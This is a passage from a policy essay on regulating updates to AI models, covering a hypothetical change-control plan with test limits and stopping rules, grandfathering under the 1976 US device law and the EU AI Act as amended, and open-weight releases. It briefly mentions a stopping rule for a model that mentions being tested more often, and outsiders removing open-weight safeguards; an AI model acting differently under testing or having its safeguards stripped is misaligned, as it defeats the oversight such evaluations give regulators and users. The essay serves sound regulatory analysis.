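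A plan can include a rule for unexpected test scores, since nobody can list unforeseen abilities in advance. Before training, the developer would write down the range in which it expects each score to fall. A score outside its range would suspend the plan, even if it was within the safety limits, because it would show that the developer had misjudged the update. The ranges must be wide enough to avoid constant false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a 90% chance that each score falls within its range, at least one score would fall outside its range in 88% of updates. If the chance for each score were 99.5%, this would happen in just under 10% of updates.

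### A hypothetical plan

The plan below is for an imaginary model, version 1.0, that has passed a full assessment. All the limits are illustrative.

**Permitted changes**

| Change | Limit |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, length and format only; nothing about what to refuse, which claims to make or when to keep working |
| Fine-tuning | Up to 20,000 examples on listed subjects, with no new reward signal and no examples that deceive the user |
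| Filters | May become stricter, if they block no more than 1 percentage point more of harmless requests |
| Compression | Same model at lower numerical precision |
| Restoring an earlier version | Any version already released under the plan, at once and without new tests |

Anything else needs a separate review. That includes new tools, weaker safeguards, a wider group of customers and publication of the weights.

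**Tests for every other change**

- The new version's success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks must be less than 5 percentage points above version 1.0's, with each version in the best harness available for it.
- Its rate of complying with dangerous requests must be less than 0.5 points above that of version 1.0, and also less than 0.5 points above that of the latest release.
- Each of these comparisons uses new test material and a 1% error rate.
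- Testers who didn't work on the update spend three days exploring the new version without a script, and any of them can refer it to the regulator.
- The developer releases the update to 5% of users for a week before everyone else gets it.

**Stopping rules**

- A version that fails a test stays unreleased. The developer may repeat the test only if an outside evaluator agrees that the test was faulty.
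- The plan is suspended if a score falls outside the predicted range, if the new version mentions being tested much more often than version 1.0 does, or if there is a serious incident.
- The plan ends after six months or ten tested candidates, whichever comes first. Candidates count even if the developer never releases them.

With the limit of ten candidates and the 1% error rate, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be at most 10%, even if all ten were unsafe.

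A large developer could afford this testing. If about 1% of dangerous requests succeed, the second test needs roughly 8,000 trials per version to give an equally safe update an 80% chance of passing. The hacking test needs about 2,000 runs per version if each version completes about half the tasks. The developer would do almost as much testing as if it cleared each version separately, but it wouldn't have to wait for the regulator each time. The regulator would set the margins before anyone sees the results, whereas the developer chooses them under the European clause on similarly safe models.

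The plan would have excluded the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used a new reward signal, and the instruction that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But that is partly hindsight, since the exclusions are based on those failures. A bad update could still come from the permitted list. For example, the plan would allow an instruction to keep answers short, like the one that made Claude worse at coding, and neither of the plan's two numerical tests would detect the damage.

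## Models already on the market when rules begin

A plan of changes has to start from a fully assessed version. When new rules begin, there may be no such version, because customers are already using models that nobody has assessed under those rules. Lawmakers usually respond with *grandfathering*, which exempts products already on the market, either temporarily or permanently.

### Three ways to exempt an old product

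Under a permanent exemption, a product that was on sale before the rules began never has to meet them. The main argument for this is that the maker designed the product, and customers came to rely on it in their work, before anybody could know what the rules would require. The exemption also spares the regulator a backlog. But newcomers pay costs that the incumbent avoids, and the exemption is worth most to the makers of the least safe products, which would have cost the most to fix.

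A grace period gives products already on the market until a fixed date to meet the new rules. Developers have time to adapt, and the regulator has time to hire staff. After that date, old and new products must meet the same rules, which is fairer to newcomers. But all the old products must comply by the same day, so a regulator that isn't ready will be tempted to postpone the date. Developers also have a reason to rush out a release just before the cut-off.

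The third form exempts a product until its maker changes it. The AI Act treats many existing systems this way. The European Commission's online copy of *Recital 177*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives the reasons as legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who use the systems. But this kind of exemption discourages improvement. Suppose, using made-up figures, that releasing a better version of an exempt product would earn its maker $200,000 but end the exemption and bring $500,000 in compliance costs. The maker will leave the product as it is, even if the new version would be safer.

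### Devices sold before 1976

The Medical Device Amendments became law on 28 May 1976. Congress wanted all Class III devices, the riskiest kind, to go through premarket approval. But it let types already on sale continue without approval until the FDA issued a regulation for each type, so the grace period had no end date.

The exemption for old devices also extended to new ones, because makers who entered the market later could avoid approval by showing that their device was substantially equivalent to one of the old types. This was fairer to newcomers, who would otherwise have faced a much more expensive route than the incumbents.

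The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Medical Devices* (2009) that the FDA had still not required approval for many of the old types by the late 1980s. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to decide by 1 December 1995 which types should stay in Class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring approval. The FDA published a strategy in 1994 but gave no completion dates.

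Between October 2002 and September 2007, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices by comparison with earlier devices. They covered 24 types of device, including certain hip joints, dental implants and automated defibrillators. In its databases, the FDA flagged 66% of the 228 as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients, compared with 25% of cleared Class II submissions. In 1994, the FDA had identified four of the types, which accounted for 39 of the clearances, as presenting an unreasonably high risk.

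In October 2008, 20 of the 24 device types could still be cleared by comparison with an earlier device. The FDA began a new effort covering 26 types in 2009, but GAO described its progress as limited in 2011. The agency missed a mid-2015 target and, according to GAO, finished in December 2019, 24 years after the deadline Congress set and more than 43 years after the original law.

The FDA did scrutinize Class III submissions in the meantime, finding 29% not substantially equivalent, compared with 3% for Class II. Money probably explains part of the delay. In 2005, an average 510(k) review cost the FDA about $18,200 and an approval review about $870,000. At those prices, the 342 Class III submissions it reviewed through 510(k) in the five years would have cost about $6 million, against nearly $300 million if all had been applications for approval. Makers would surely have filed fewer applications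 under the stricter rule, but the gap is large enough to show why an agency might keep putting the job off.

### Chains that start from an unassessed product

GAO pointed out that a device submitted in 2008 could be compared with the 20th iteration of a type that was on the market before 1976. Comparing every version directly with the original would keep small differences from adding up over successive comparisons. But if nobody has assessed the original, the regulator still doesn't know how risky it was.

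Experience on the market is a partial substitute for an assessment. A hip joint that surgeons have implanted for 20 years without unusual trouble is probably tolerable. Such experience is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If a model has handled 10 million conversations without a known catastrophe, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 in 10 million, provided that the conversations are independent and somebody would have noticed a catastrophe. At a billion conversations a month, that upper limit corresponds to about 300 catastrophes a month.

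The arguments for grandfathering don't justify using an exempt model as a reference. Customers who rely on an old model need it to stay available, and its developer can fairly object to having to withdraw it overnight. Neither loses anything they were relying on if a regulator refuses to clear other models by comparison with it. A law could therefore let an old model stay on sale while requiring a full assessment before anyone uses it as a reference. The best objection is the regulator's workload, but one assessment of a popular reference would serve every model compared with it.

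### The European dates

European law uses both grace periods and exemptions that last until a system is changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows the original wording of the relevant article alongside the wording as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider must do |
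|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
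| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the August 2027 date for general-purpose models, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The cut-off for high-risk systems was originally 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it along with the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in October 2027 is now exempt, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start.

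Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system counts as already on the market once its provider has lawfully sold a single unit. The provider can then keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same interpretation. The rule makes sense for a machine whose production run begins before the deadline and ends after it. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so one sale on 1 December 2027 could exempt unlimited later sales from the new obligations.

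The exemption ends with a "significant change", and COBALT, another law firm, complains that the Omnibus doesn't define how much change that requires. The European Commission's copy of Recital 177 equates the term with "substantial modification", the Act's existing term for certain unplanned changes to high-risk systems. But the recital covers changes in "design or intended purpose", while the article mentions only designs. If a provider starts selling an unchanged system for a new purpose, the exemption would seem to end under the recital but continue under the article. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

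The Act's bans apply even to old high-risk systems. The Omnibus added a ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It takes effect on 2 December 2026, however long a system has been on sale. Lawmakers can therefore exempt old systems from ordinary duties and still act immediately against the worst uses.

### A model released in July 2025 and updated in 2026

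Suppose a developer released a model in July 2025 and updated it in March 2026 with more reinforcement learning. Training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. The developer has signed the European code of practice and also sells the model in California.

The developer has until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for the July version. The March update probably shares that deadline, since the Commission treats a model that its developer trains further as the same model. If the developer had built the March version on a new pretraining run, the duties would have applied when it went on sale. This is the rule for any model first released since August 2025, according to a Commission notice reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A developer can therefore delay compliance by continuing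 to improve an old base model, although competition limits how long that is worth doing.

By signing the code, the developer also promised to keep assessing its models throughout their lifecycles. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full assessment before release and again when certain conditions are met. Those conditions mostly concern an existing report to the AI Office, and no such report exists yet for this model. It is therefore unclear whether the March update requires a full assessment before August 2027.

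Products built on the model can have earlier deadlines. If the developer launched a chatbot based on it in July 2025, the developer has to start marking the chatbot's output by 2 December 2026, eight months before the duties for the model itself begin.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The July 2025 release came before the law, so it needs no report, and whether the March update needs one depends largely on the developer's own framework. The duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents apply regardless of when a model came out, so they cover models already deployed. The New York and Illinois laws probably treat older models similarly, though the details depend on each law's wording.

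Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), only a model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference for later versions without a full assessment. A model released on 5 July qualifies if it meets the other conditions, but one released on 20 July qualifies only after its developer has fully assessed it and reported to the AI Office, even though both have the same grace period under the AI Act.

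The March update can't use the shortcut in either case, because the code compares individual versions and this one went on sale in 2026. So the update keeps the old date for legal deadlines but probably not for serving as a reference.

"Unassessed" here means not assessed under the code. When the code came out, its drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market. The developers had tested these models, but no developer had to show the AI Office that their risks were acceptable before using them as references.

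The code limits the damage better than American device law did. A new model can't score appreciably higher than its reference on the relevant tests, so an unassessed model from mid-2025 can only help clear models that are about as capable. If models cleared by comparison can't become references themselves, the result is many models that each depend directly on one old model, rather than a long chain. If that old model turned out to be unsafe, they would all lose their reference at once.

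The date-based exemption has no expiry date. A developer that stops selling the July model before August 2027 may never have to assess it, but could still use it as a reference model, because the code doesn't require reference models to be on sale. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years. A review in the summer of 2027 would be a good time to end the exemption, since developers will by then have to assess any old models they still sell.

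### Weights that anyone can download

Grandfathering assumes that the developer or the regulator can still do something about an old product. A developer that has published a model's weights can still assess the model, warn people about it and stop distributing it, but it can't recall or change the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies are permanently exempt in practice, even if the law doesn't exempt them.

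Waiting to review an existing model until it changes doesn't help much. Outsiders can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with far less compute than the EU's threshold, which is one-third of the compute used to train the original model, and the original developer may not know the modified version exists.

Under the Omnibus's ban on intimate images, a provider must respond when people get around its safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital mentions open-source releases as an example. This limit avoids ordering developers to do the impossible. But if a developer has fewer duties after release because it chose a kind of release it can't undo, the regulator should demand more beforehand. This is a strong reason to require a full assessment before a developer first publishes a model's weights, even if a hosted version has already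 been cleared.

Some people would still want to use a published model as a reference, even a dangerous one. Anyone who wants to misuse it already can, so a new model that is no more capable may add little risk. The European code accepts this reasoning for security and doesn't require developers to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The reasoning is less convincing for clearance, because a hosted model is easier to use than one people have to run themselves and may reach far more people.

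The argument is also risky if it allows even small increases over the best model already public, because the increases add up across open-weight releases and no regulator can reverse them. With hosted models, a regulator that finds this drift can at least order developers to restore an earlier version.

A late assessment of an open-weight model is still worth doing. The weights remain available, so evaluators can test them years later with better methods and without the developer's permission. If they find that the model is good at attacking a certain kind of software, the companies that maintain that software can fix it, and the regulator can stop clearing new models by comparison with the old one.
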